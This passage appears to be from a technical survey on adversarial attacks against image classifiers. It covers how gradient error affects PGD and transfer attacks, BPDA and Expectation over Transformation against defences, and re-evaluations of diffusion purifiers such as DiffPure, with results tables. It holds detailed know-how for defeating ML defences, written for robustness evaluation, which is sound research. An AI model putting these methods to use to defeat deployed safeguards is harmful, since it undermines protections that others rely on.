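An attack can still succeed with such poor gradients because each step draws new directions. On a linear loss, the sum of the estimates from 1,000 steps is as accurate as one estimate from 50,000 directions, with a cosine of 0.50 to the true gradient. If the attack reused the same 50 directions at every step, the cosine would stay at 0.018. The query-only method that Du and colleagues used for comparison succeeded on every image, which suggests that the noise also averages out in practice.

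An attacker with a fixed number of queries has to choose between a few accurate steps and many noisy ones. On a linear loss without the sign function, the choice doesn't matter because the result depends only on the total number of directions. On a curved loss, a noisy step has to be short. By the inequality from the theory section, the best guaranteed gain per step is proportional to the squared cosine, n/(n + d). The gain per query is then proportional to 1/(n + d), which barely changes while n is much smaller than d. Only once n is comparable to d would the attacker do better to take a step and estimate the gradient again than to make more queries at the same point.

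The sign function makes the step size more important. If all gradient entries are again equally large, about 50.7% of the signs are correct at each step with 50 directions, so each pixel moves almost at random between its two limits. In the long run, steps of ε/10 achieve only 11% of the exact gain on a linear loss, while steps of ε/100 achieve 67%, but only after thousands of steps. An evaluator who added steps without shortening them would see the attack level off early and might blame accumulated error, although the errors here are independent. Averaging the estimates over several steps before taking the sign would reduce variance but add some bias, because the average would include gradients from earlier points.

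## Experiments with gradients from another model

In a transfer attack, the attacker runs PGD on a surrogate model and then gives the resulting input to the target model. Each gradient is exact for the surrogate but only an estimate of the target's gradient, and the error is the difference between the two. Much of this error persists from step to step because neither model's weights change during the attack. If the surrogate is sensitive to a texture that the target ignores, part of every step goes toward changing that texture. The error still varies somewhat, because both gradients change as the input changes.

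### How the two losses separate

Suppose the surrogate's loss is the two-coordinate loss from the first section, 2a + b − 20ab, and the target's loss is 2a + b. The limit is again 0.10 and the step size 0.06. At the start, both gradients are (2, 1), so the surrogate's gradient has no error at that point.

| Attack on the surrogate | Point reached | Rise in surrogate's loss | Rise in target's loss | Cosine of the two gradients there |
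|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 step | (0.06, 0.06) | 0.108 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| 2 steps | (0.10, 0.00) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 steps | (0.10, −0.06) | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| 4 steps | (0.10, −0.10) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| FGSM | (0.10, 0.10) | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.45 |

The surrogate's loss rises at every PGD step, while the target's loss peaks after two steps and then falls. FGSM does poorly on the surrogate but reaches the target's maximum. The later PGD steps increase the surrogate's loss through the term −20ab, which the target doesn't have. Researchers call this overfitting to the surrogate, by analogy with a model that memorises its training data. The target's loss falls even though the cosine similarity between the two models' gradients never drops below 0.60 on the PGD path, because clipping blocks movement in the one coordinate on which the gradients still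 agree.

### One step against many

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, compared how often one-step (FGSM) and iterative adversarial examples transferred between four ImageNet classifiers from the Inception family. Two of them were Inception v3 networks that differed only in random initialisation and the order of their training data. Each pixel value could change by at most 16 of the 255 brightness levels, and the iterative attack took 20 steps of one level each. Averaged over the twelve pairs of surrogate and target, FGSM examples transferred 54% of the time and iterative examples 39%.

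These rates cover only the images on which the attack had fooled the surrogate. FGSM fools the surrogate less often, so its successes probably include a larger share of easy images. Kurakin and colleagues also report error rates for all the attacked images, which average 51% for FGSM and 46% for the iterative attack. Both figures include images that the target would have misclassified anyway. In the transfer from one Inception v3 network to its twin, the rates were 52% and 51%, although the extra steps had raised the surrogate's own error rate from 65% to 78%. The difference is larger when an error means that the correct label isn't among the model's five most likely answers, with averages of 26% for FGSM and 17% for the iterative attack. Kurakin and colleagues suggested overfitting as one possible explanation but didn't test it.

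Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, varied the number of steps from one to ten. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all their models classified correctly, the same limit of 16, and a step size of 16 divided by the number of steps. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the success of the plain iterative attack on other models gradually fell as steps increased. The success of the momentum attack MI-FGSM stayed high. These are the success rates at the end of the curves:

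| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| Ten plain steps | 100.0% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 100.0% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

Across all twelve pairs of normally trained models, the average success rate was 24.2% for ten plain steps, 28.6% for one step and 52.4% for ten momentum steps. One step did better than ten plain steps in ten of the pairs. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* (2020) extended the comparison to 20 steps, again from Inception v3 to Inception v4, and found that transfer fell for several iterative methods as the number of steps grew.

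The step size complicates the comparison. With ten steps of 1.6 levels, a pixel reaches the limit only if all ten steps move it in the same direction, whereas FGSM moves every pixel the full distance. Kurakin and colleagues found that transfer increases with the size of the change, so FGSM has an advantage unrelated to gradient error. However, the steps in their own iterative attack added up to slightly more than the limit, and that attack still trailed FGSM by a similar margin.

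Dong and colleagues then replaced the single surrogate with three models, averaged their logits, and tested the attack on a fourth. Ten plain steps beat one step on every held-out model, with an average success rate of 57.8% against 40.1%. Averaging probably reduces the part of the gradient that is peculiar to each model. If each gradient is the sum of a shared part and a private part, all these parts are at right angles to one another, and any two models' gradients have a cosine of 0.3, then the average of three gradients has a cosine of 0.41 with a fourth. So extra steps aren't harmful in themselves, and they can help a great deal with a better surrogate. The ensemble results vary with the norm, though. When the held-out model was an Inception-ResNet v2 trained to resist attacks, iterating raised the success rate from 6.4% to 9.9% under the max norm but lowered it from 32.4% to 19.9% under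 an ℓ2 limit.

### Why momentum helps here

MI-FGSM steps along the sign of a running total of gradients, which makes it a different algorithm from the accelerated methods in which, according to theory, gradient errors can accumulate. Its gains from momentum therefore need not contradict that theory. Dong and colleagues rescaled each gradient to the same total size before adding it. They found that successive moves pointed in more similar directions than without momentum, and they argue that this helps the attack escape local maxima that exist only in the surrogate. They also mention that steadier directions produce a larger total change, which could help transfer by itself.

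Summing gradients would reduce the error if the private part of the surrogate's gradient varied more along the path than the shared part, because the private part would then partly cancel, like independent noise. The success of momentum therefore suggests that some of a surrogate's error varies along the path, but Dong and colleagues don't confirm this, since they don't compare the summed gradient with the target's gradient.

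*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) modified surrogate models so that perturbations made with them transferred better, and found that the loss around those perturbations was flatter. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the modified surrogate had smaller gradients everywhere, with the largest reduction at points that PGD had reached. The target may not share the surrogate's sharp peaks, and a flatter loss has fewer of them for an attack to climb.

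Even with momentum, the directions are not steady. Zhu, Ren and colleagues, in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Gradient Relevance Attack*, examined five popular attacks, including MI-FGSM, with ten steps of 1.6 levels each. The average pixel ended only 10 to 11 levels from its original value, out of a possible 16, because pixels kept reversing direction. More than half were still reversing between the last steps. Few had stopped early, since more than 95% kept changing throughout.

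An average change of about 10.5 levels means that a typical pixel took roughly 8.3 steps one way and 1.7 back. Each backward step can cause at most two reversals, so no more than about 38% of pixels reversed between one step and the next, on average. If more than half reversed at the end, fewer must have done so earlier. The attack apparently makes steady progress at first and then moves back and forth, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as overshooting an optimum with a fixed step size. The gradients are exact for the surrogate, so the reversals themselves aren't evidence of gradient error. But they make the later steps less useful, which could look like accumulated error on a curve of target success.

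Their gradient relevance attack multiplies a pixel's step size by a factor below 1 each time its direction reverses. It also mixes the current gradient with the average gradient at 20 nearby points, giving that average more weight when the two disagree. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, its success rate on Inception v4 was 87.1%, up from 82.6% for the best earlier attack tested. On the attack-resistant Inception-ResNet v2, the success rate rose from 19.2% to 39.8%. Because the attack changes both the step size and the gradients, this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from smaller late steps and how much from better directions. The results do suggest that perturbation size doesn't fully explain momentum's advantage, since MI-FGSM changed pixels less than FGSM on average and still transferred better.

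### Targeted attacks that stopped too early

Targeted attacks, which must produce one chosen label, transfer between models much less easily than untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong label. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a team that ran ten-step targeted attacks on single surrogate models reported hit rates close to zero on other models.

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, showed that earlier studies had stopped targeted transfer attacks too soon. Those studies typically allowed at most 20 steps, by analogy with untargeted attacks, which level off quickly, but targeted attacks keep improving for far longer. *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2024) puts convergence at about 300 steps for targeted attacks and about ten for untargeted ones. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports success rates on 1,000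 images for an attack that uses the logit loss described below. For one pair of models, success rose from 31.4% after 20 steps to 64.0% after 100 and 71.8% after 300. For a harder pair, it rose from 3.4% to 9.9% and then 11.6%. In all twelve results for this attack, success increased both from 20 to 100 steps and from 100 to 300.

Zhao and colleagues also tested which additions to the plain attack mattered. Randomly resizing and padding the image at every step made a large difference even without the others. Smoothing the gradient with a fixed kernel and adding momentum each did little alone. They suggest that the random changes stop the attack from fitting details of the surrogate. In effect, each step uses a slightly different surrogate, which turns part of the persistent error into independent error. Independent error should produce a success curve that starts low and climbs for a long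 time. The weak result for momentum fits less well with the idea that summing gradients removes surrogate-specific error, since removing that error should help targeted attacks too.

The choice of loss matters as well. A targeted attack with cross-entropy tries to lower −log pₜ, where pₜ is the surrogate's probability for the chosen label t. The gradient of this loss with respect to the input is

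(1 − pₜ) · (Σ qⱼ∇zⱼ − ∇zₜ)

where zⱼ is the logit of class j and qⱼ is that class's share of the probability not yet given to t. As pₜ approaches 1, the first factor shrinks to zero. Zhao and colleagues argue that this stalls the attack, and they replace the loss with −zₜ, whose derivative with respect to zₜ is always −1. Their logit loss did much better than cross-entropy.

The shrinking factor can't be the whole reason, because the sign function removes it and MI-FGSM rescales every gradient. It should matter only once rounding errors become significant. The gradients of the two losses also differ in direction. Cross-entropy uses part of each step to lower the surrogate's strongest competing classes, which may not be the target model's strongest competitors. The logit loss only raises the chosen class. Zhao and colleagues found that the C&W loss, which also lowers the strongest competitor,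 did consistently worse than the logit loss. This fits the explanation based on direction, but C&W attacks commonly stop increasing the chosen class's lead once it reaches a set margin, which could also explain the result. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) reports that another group improved transfer by scaling the logits down so that the loss saturates later. Scaling also changes the weights qⱼ, so this result doesn't settle which explanation is right.

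The targeted and untargeted results are compatible. A single untargeted step already fools the target model on more than a quarter of images, so later steps can undo successes, whereas a targeted attack starts with a success rate near zero and has almost none to undo. The step sizes probably differ too. Dong and colleagues shortened their steps as they added more, so adding steps did not let the attack move farther. The figures for 20, 100 and 300 steps in *Logit Margin Matters* appear to come from single runs, in which each extra step adds distance and can correct earlier steps.

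The advice to use few steps has persisted for plain untargeted attacks. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example* (2023) found that one step transferred better than four or more, and proposed that directions near the original input transfer best. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) tested longer attacks, running four on Inception v3, including a variant of iterative FGSM. Success on Inception v3 rose with the number of steps, but success on three other models stayed low. By 400 steps of the variant, Inception v3 correctly classified several examples that had fooled it earlier, so an attack can lose successes even when its gradients are exact. These attacks differ from standard PGD, which limits the comparison.

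### Does gradient alignment predict transfer?

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* that if the target's loss is linear and the perturbation is limited in Euclidean distance, the cosine similarity of the two models' gradients equals the fraction of the largest possible loss increase that the transfer attack achieves.

They tested the idea on several kinds of classifier, including neural networks and support vector machines. In one experiment, the models distinguished handwritten eights from nines. The surrogate and the target trained on separate sets of 5,900 images each, and the researchers repeated the experiment with ten different splits of the data. Surrogates whose gradients aligned better with the target's produced attacks that transferred better. Simpler, more strongly regularised models usually made better surrogates, because their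 loss changed less when the training data changed. The length of the target's own gradient also mattered, because if it is short, even a perfectly aligned attack may not raise the loss enough to cause an error.

Demontis and colleagues measured alignment at the original input, so their measurement is a better guide to single-step attacks than to multi-step ones. In the example at the start of this section, the cosine at the original input is 1, but the four-step attack achieves only a third of the possible gain on the target.

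Cosine similarity is also the same in both directions, while transfer often isn't. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how ten-step PGD attacks with a limit of 4/255 transfer between two versions of ResNet-50, one trained normally and one trained to resist attacks. Attacks computed on the robust version fooled the normal one on 5.6% of 500 images, while attacks computed on the normal version fooled the robust one on 0.4%. The robust version's greater resistance doesn't fully explain the difference, because dividing each rate by the success rate of exact gradients on the same target still gives 5.6% and 1.2%. This comparison is rough, since the 0.4% represents only two images.

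Their results also raise doubts about the older tests, which allowed pixel changes of up to 16/255. Wang and colleagues argue that changes of that size can damage an image enough to mislead many models, even if the models share no adversarial direction. When they reduced the limit from 16/255 to 4/255, the average transfer rate of plain PGD from a normal ResNet-50 fell from 6.2% to 2.8%. General damage would favour FGSM, which changes every pixel by the maximum allowed, so this damage may explain some of the one-step advantage that researchers have attributed to overfitting.

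### Transfer between purification defences

Wang and colleagues report much higher transfer between purifiers, which try to remove an attack from an image before the image reaches the classifier. Some purifiers blur or compress the image, and others partly regenerate it with a diffusion model, which builds images by removing noise in stages. Every system used the same ResNet-50 classifier, so the surrogate differed from the target only in its purifier. This makes the surrogate more similar to a pruned copy of the target than to a separately trained model.

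The main attack took 40 signed steps through a light diffusion purifier called DDIM, with a limit of 4/255, and averaged five random runs of the purifier at each step. The table gives error rates for five of the eight target purifiers.

| Target purifier | No attack | PGD on the classifier alone | PGD through a mean filter | PGD through DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 13.0% | 31.4% | 100.0% (exact) | 94.2% |
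| JPEG compression | 10.6% | 19.4% | 35.8% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 4.8% | 6.0% | 7.4% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6% | 5.0% | 8.8% | 58.0% |
| SSNI | 2.2% | 6.2% | 13.2% | 91.2% |

The last three are diffusion purifiers. Across all eight purifiers and the undefended classifier, the DDIM attack averaged 80.4%, while attacks through a mean filter and a Gaussian filter averaged 41.2% and 45.4%. These rates count every wrong answer, including those the purifier causes without an attack. Ordinary PGD therefore had almost no effect on DiffPure, while the DDIM attack defeated it on most images.

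The choice of surrogate matters, even over 40 steps. Wang and colleagues attribute this to shared sensitivity. They added random noise to each image and mapped the pixels of the purified output that still responded unstably. These maps were positively correlated for every pair of purifiers. But they show only where a purifier is sensitive, not the direction of its response, so they don't measure gradient error. A positive correlation also isn't enough for strong transfer, since attacks through the mean filter barely affected DiffPure.

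An earlier attack, DiffPGD, used the same DDIM surrogate without averaging over random runs, and its average success rate was 66.0%. If averaging is the only important difference, reducing the independent error at each step added about 14 percentage points, so forty signed steps hadn't removed that error on their own. However, Wang and colleagues kept the number of steps fixed for each type of system, so their experiments can't show whether the harm from a poor surrogate grows during an attack.

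### What the target's success rate leaves out

Transfer experiments usually record only whether the target misclassifies the final input. The attacker can't see the target's loss, so the attack continues after that loss has peaked. PGDTransfer, the attack Wang and colleagues used, keeps the best point it finds, but it ranks points by the surrogate's loss.

A researcher with access to both models could compute the target's gradient at every step, but these studies seldom do. Dong and colleagues report the cosines between successive moves of the same attack, and Zhu and colleagues count reversals within an attack. Neither measures how much the surrogate's gradient differs from the target's as the attack proceeds.

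Without that measurement, a falling success curve is ambiguous. Earlier errors may have moved the input to places where the gradients differ more, or the gradients may differ more away from the original input in general, even on the path of an exact attack. In the two-coordinate example, an attack with the target's own gradients moves the input to (0.06, 0.06) and then to (0.10, 0.10). The surrogate's gradient there has a cosine of −0.45 with the target's, which is worse than anywhere on the transfer attack's path. Although the transfer attack lowers the target's loss, the surrogate's gradient would have become less accurate even without earlier errors.

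## Defences re-examined with better gradients

Published defences allow a cleaner comparison of gradients than transfer attacks, which use the gradient of a different model from the one they attack. One group can test a defence with an approximate gradient, and another can attack the same defence with a better one. If accuracy falls sharply at the same perturbation limit, the first test overstated robustness. The second attack often differs in other ways too, such as its loss or number of steps, so the gradient may not account for the whole fall.

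Some defences are hard to attack because of gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the gradient is little help in finding them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masking. Some contained operations with no useful derivative. Some behaved randomly, so the gradient from one run was a poor guide to the next. Others chained so many computations together that the gradient vanished or exploded.

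### A stand-in for the backward pass

For operations with no useful derivative, Athalye and his co-authors introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.1 before classifying the image. One pixel starts at 0.42, and the classifier's loss is 100(u − 0.41)², where u is the rounded value. The perturbation limit is 0.10 and the step size is 0.04. One BPDA step works like this:

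1. Run the defended model as usual. The pixel rounds to 0.4, where the loss is 0.01.
2. Compute the classifier's derivative at the rounded value, which is 200(0.4 − 0.41) = −2.
3. Carry this derivative back through the rounding. The true slope of the rounding is zero, which would erase the gradient. BPDA uses the slope of a similar smooth function instead. Here that function is g(x) = x, with slope 1, so the gradient stays at −2.
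4. Take a signed step, which moves the pixel to 0.38.

The pixel still rounds to 0.4, so the loss hasn't changed and the next gradient is again −2. The second step reaches 0.34, which rounds to 0.3, and the loss jumps to 1.21.

BPDA changes only the backward pass. If the attacker also left the rounding out of the forward pass, the derivative at 0.42 would be +2 and the pixel would rise to 0.52. The defended model would round that to 0.5, where the loss is only 0.81. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in on both passes, rather than only the backward pass, was many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another.

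They also write that BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients, because each step is slightly wrong. They ran each attack until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps. They argue that the approximation is good enough to find an adversarial example once its errors average out over many steps. This is nearly the opposite of the claim that errors compound, but they don't measure the gradient error or plot success against steps. In the rounding example, the attack also needed a second step, even though the stand-in got the direction right both times, because the loss can't change until the pixel crosses a rounding boundary.

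### The first revisions

The table shows five of the results. The limits are in the max norm except for the image transformations, where the limit is a normalised ℓ2 distance.

| Defence | Data | Limit | Earlier accuracy | Revised accuracy | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 50% | 0% | BPDA |
| The same, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 80% | 30% | BPDA |
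| Image transformations | ImageNet | 0.01 | Over 60% | 0% | BPDA, averaged over random runs |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 46% | 9% | BPDA |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% | Average over random runs |

Thermometer encoding turns each pixel into a row of on/off digits, with more digits on for brighter pixels. The earlier attack searched over these digits, so the new attack changed the algorithm as well as the gradient. In the original evaluation, adversarial examples from another model reduced accuracy to 67%, which was lower than the attack with full access to the defence achieved. This was a warning sign, because an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it.

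PixelDefend uses a generative model to move each image towards more probable images before classifying it. Its designers had dismissed an attack through the whole defence as too difficult, so the attack that BPDA replaced ignored part of the model. The image transformations include JPEG compression and rebuilding a picture from patches of clean ones. Their designers had no successful attack with full access. In both cases, the revision shows the effect of having a usable gradient where there had been none, a much larger change than improving a cosine similarity from 0.4 to 0.6.

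BPDA was less successful against Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the closest one its generator can produce. On MNIST, the attack left accuracy at 55%. Athalye and colleagues showed that the generator can produce adversarial images, so a perfect version of the defence would have had 0% accuracy. The real defence searches imperfectly for the closest image, so it alters these adversarial images and makes some of them harmless. The remaining 55% could therefore come partly from real protection and partly from error in BPDA's stand-in.

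Better attacks don't always lower a reported result. The CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and his colleagues trained on PGD examples kept 47% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.031, and Athalye's group couldn't bring its accuracy below the original claim.

### Using the stand-in where it doesn't fit

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen later defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) and circumvented all of them. Almost all had already faced attacks designed for them, but researchers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. BPDA is easy to misuse in this way. Using g(x) = x as the stand-in often works for a denoising preprocessor, but only if the output stays close to the input.

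According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, this condition holds for blurring filters and JPEG compression, which leave clean images almost unchanged. Diffusion purifiers substantially alter even clean images, so a slope of 1 describes them poorly. Tramèr and colleagues also advise attacking the full defence whenever an attacker can differentiate all of it. Using BPDA on a differentiable purifier adds avoidable error.

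An exact gradient can also be of little use. One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the input can alter which outputs survive, so the gradient at one point poorly predicts the loss one step away. For losses like this, Tramèr's group sometimes had more success with attacks that only query the model. A better gradient would not have repaired some of the other attacks they examined, because the loss was such a poor measure of success that even its maximum might not fool the model.

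### Averaging over a random defence

If a defence behaves randomly, its loss varies from run to run. The attacker can aim for the average loss, whose gradient is the average of the gradients from individual runs:

∇E[f_r(x)] = E[∇f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n)·(∇f_r₁(x) + … + ∇f_rₙ(x))

Here r stands for the defence's random choices, and r₁ to rₙ are independent draws. This method, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), leaves an independent error that shrinks as n grows. With 20 draws, the error's typical length is 1/√20, or about 22%, of its length with one draw.

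The defence based on random resizing and padding shows why the draws should be new at each step. Its designers had attacked it with a small fixed set of resizing patterns, and Athalye and colleagues found that this attack overfitted to those patterns. Reusing patterns makes the sampling error persist from step to step, while drawing new ones from the full range each time makes it independent between steps. With this change, accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. The new attack may also have used more patterns per step, so the new draws might not explain the whole fall.

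The original test of stochastic activation pruning, a defence that randomly switches off neurons, used a single gradient step. The new attack changed two things at once by taking many steps and averaging the gradient over ten random draws at each step. It reduced accuracy to 9% at a perturbation limit of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. A numerical fault in the gradient also needed repair.

Randomness also affects the scoring. Suppose an attacked image fools the defence in 30% of runs. If the evaluator runs the defence once per image, 70% of such images count as robust. If the attack succeeds when any of ten runs is wrong, only about 3% count as robust. If all ten runs must be wrong, almost all the images count as robust. Athalye's group used this last rule, the strictest for the attacker, on random resizing and still reduced robust accuracy to 0%. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion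 Models* (2025) describes the proper treatment of randomness as still under debate.

### Error inside a single gradient

Diffusion purifiers combine randomness with a very long computation. DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced, first adds random noise to the image:

x_noisy = √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise

where a is below 1 and sets the amount of noise. A diffusion model then removes the noise in small steps, which should remove the adversarial change too. In the main CIFAR-10 test under the max norm, the defence took 100 denoising steps.

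Ordinary backpropagation needs the intermediate values from every denoising step, so its memory use grows with the number of steps. Nie and colleagues kept memory use constant with the adjoint method, which starts from the purified image and solves a second equation backwards, recovering the intermediate images and the gradient together. The gradient would be exact if the solver were exact, but real solvers take finite steps, so the recovered images differ slightly from those in the forward pass.

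For example, suppose a denoising step turns a single number x into x + 0.1x², and the input is 1. The output is 1.1, and the exact derivative is 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2. A simple adjoint solver has only the output, so it evaluates the derivative there and gets 1 + 0.2 × 1.1 = 1.22, which is 1.7% too high. If 100 consecutive steps each had this relative error, the final derivative would be 5.2 times too large. The excess would not affect a signed attack if it were the same for every pixel. In a real purifier, the pixels affect one another and the errors differ, so some gradient signs can change.

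The solver's error compounds across the denoising steps within one gradient. Each PGD step starts a new backward calculation, so the error can affect later PGD steps only through the image that earlier ones produced.

Alternatively, the attacker can shorten the backward pass by removing the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps and backpropagating exactly through this shorter process. This gives the exact gradient of a slightly different defence, so part of the gradient's error probably persists from one PGD step to the next, as with a pruned copy.

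### DiffPure under better gradients

Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% robust accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255, using AutoAttack with adjoint gradients and 20 random draws per step. Under BPDA, the figure was 81.40%. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, repeated the test with PGD and several kinds of gradient. They used 512 images, the same limit, 200 PGD steps and 20 draws throughout. They also tested a version of DiffPure that adds random noise at the start but denoises deterministically.

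| Defence | Gradient | Denoising steps in the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 100 steps | Adjoint | 100 | 74.4% |
| Random, 100 steps | Shortened | 20 | 46.8% |
| Random, 100 steps | Shortened | 10 | 50.1% |
| Random, 100 steps | Shortened | 4 | 62.9% |
| Deterministic, 10 steps | Adjoint | 10 | 70.5% |
| Deterministic, 10 steps | Full backpropagation | 10 | 36.0% |
| Deterministic, 10 steps | Shortened | 4 | 36.4% |

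The clearest result comes from the deterministic version, where replacing the adjoint gradient with the full one lowered measured accuracy by 34.5 points, with the defence, the perturbation limit and the number of PGD steps unchanged. On the random version, measured accuracy rose as the attacker shortened the process further, so a rougher gradient made the defence look more robust.

The comparison doesn't show that adjoint gradients are always bad. Nie and colleagues also used AutoAttack with adjoint gradients on a deterministic version and measured 39.86%, only about four points above Lee and Kim's full-gradient result. Differences in the solver or its step size could explain why the same method worked well in one study and badly in the other. Lee and Kim stress that the adjoint method depends on its solver.

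More denoising steps in the attack don't always make it stronger. When the defence added noise for twice as long as usual, extra denoising steps sometimes weakened Lee and Kim's attack. Some defences purify the image several times in a row. The best attack against three rounds of purification used gradients through two rounds, and the best against five used gradients through three. A gradient computed through a closer copy of the defence may be less useful if the computation is very long.

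### When the stand-in hides differences

Lee and Kim also compared attacks using BPDA with attacks using better gradients on several purifiers, again on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. ADP and GDMP use diffusion models or closely related models, whereas DISCO uses a separate network to estimate the clean colour of each pixel.

| Defence | Accuracy under BPDA | Better gradient | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
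| ADP | 66.9% | Full | 33.5% |
| DiffPure | 81.5% | Shortened | 46.8% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | Shortened | 24.1% |
| DISCO | 47.2% | Full | 0.0% |

In Lee and Kim's settings, BPDA ran for 100 steps and PGD for 200, so switching from BPDA to PGD on the three diffusion-type purifiers doubled the number of steps as well as making the gradients more accurate. If BPDA needs more steps than an exact-gradient attack, this comparison puts it at a disadvantage. Both attacks used a step size of 0.007, which can move a pixel from its original value to the limit in five steps. BPDA's 100 steps were therefore more than enough to cover that distance, but it might still have improved with 200.

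A poor gradient can also hide which version of a defence is better. GDMP can use a similarity measure to guide purification, keeping the purified image close to the original. Under BPDA, the unguided version and two guided versions all scored between 74.0% and 75.6%. With shortened gradients, the unguided version scored 38.4% and the guided versions scored 24.1% and 6.9%, so guidance that seemed harmless under BPDA had badly weakened the defence.

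A better gradient may also have reversed a finding about purification. Nie and colleagues reported that purifying images before passing them to an adversarially trained classifier made it more robust. In Lee and Kim's tests, purification reduced the robust accuracy of one such classifier from 69.0% to 58.2%, and to 53.0% with more noise. The two studies used different classifiers and attacks, so the gradient may not be the only reason for the different results.

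Lee and Kim also tested SODEF, which adds a neural ODE to a classifier. A neural ODE computes its output by solving a differential equation, so the adjoint method applies here too, although SODEF involves no random denoising. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the classifier alone was 53.7% accurate. Adding SODEF appeared to help when the attack used adjoint gradients, raising accuracy to 57.8%, but to do harm when it used direct backpropagation, lowering accuracy to 49.3%.

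### Separating randomness from gradient error

Random denoising seemed essential in the original DiffPure results. The random version kept 70.6% accuracy, compared with 39.9% for the deterministic one, a difference of 30.8 points, and Nie and colleagues suggested that randomness strengthened the defence. With the best gradients Lee and Kim tried, the difference was 10.9 points. The two studies used different attacks, but the comparison suggests that much of the apparent benefit came from the difficulty of computing a good gradient through a random process. Even the remaining difference may include some gradient error, since the attack on the random version still used a shortened process.

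*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) uses what it calls a deterministic white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the random choices that the defence will make, so the defence can't benefit from their unpredictability. The paper concludes that diffusion purifiers, despite their name, do little to remove the adversarial change and mainly rely on randomness to evade effective attack directions. This randomness still hinders an attacker who can't predict it.

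Later evaluations reduced the error in the gradient but took more computation. *Gradient checkpointing* keeps only some intermediate values in memory and recomputes the others when the backward pass needs them. Because it reruns the same forward computation, it avoids the adjoint method's reconstruction error. *ADBM* (2024) evaluated DiffPure with checkpointing, many random draws and many PGD steps, changing all three at once. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* cites a re-evaluated accuracy of 45.83%, about one point below Lee and Kim's figure. If the settings were comparable, shortening the process to 20 steps had weakened Lee and Kim's attack very little.

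*DiffAttack* (2023) found that purifiers with short diffusion processes were particularly vulnerable on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and attributed this partly to their gradients being easier to compute. A longer process may therefore appear more robust because it removes more of the attack or because its gradient is harder to compute. *DiffAttack* also introduced a new loss, which makes it harder to judge how much its gradients contributed to the results.

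*Keep It Real* (2025) describes two attacks on diffusion purifiers. The first used a separate image network as a stand-in for the purifier, but the network apparently failed to reproduce the large random variation in the purifier's output. The second computed the full gradient through a purifier with nine diffusion steps. After 100 PGD steps, the worst-case estimate of accuracy was 14.1%. This attack took two days on two A100 processors. The second purifier was weaker than the first, so the difference in the attacks' success isn't a fair measure of the difference in their gradients.

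Some newer purifiers use few enough steps to make full gradients practical. *NADD* (2026) evaluates a purifier by backpropagating through all 38 denoising steps, with 20 random draws. For comparison, a 200-step attack with 20 draws on the original 100-step DiffPure would need 400,000 denoising steps per image, plus a backward pass through each.

*TARO* (2026) reports that DiffBreak, an attack Kassis and colleagues introduced in 2025, reduces the accuracy of a newer version of DiffPure to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. DiffBreak makes smooth, low-frequency changes and limits them by a measure of how similar two images look to people, rather than by a fixed limit on the change to each pixel. It therefore searches a different set of images from PGD at 8/255, so the result provides little evidence about gradient error. *TARO* also proposes its own purifier, which remained substantially more robust under this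 attack. Tramèr and colleagues advise testing each defence with an attack designed specifically for it, so this purifier needs such a test as well.

### Spiking networks and the choice of surrogate

In a spiking neural network, each neuron adds up its input over time in a quantity called the membrane potential. When the potential reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike, changing its output from 0 to 1. The slope of this step is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. Training therefore replaces the slope with a surrogate gradient, as BPDA does for a preprocessor.

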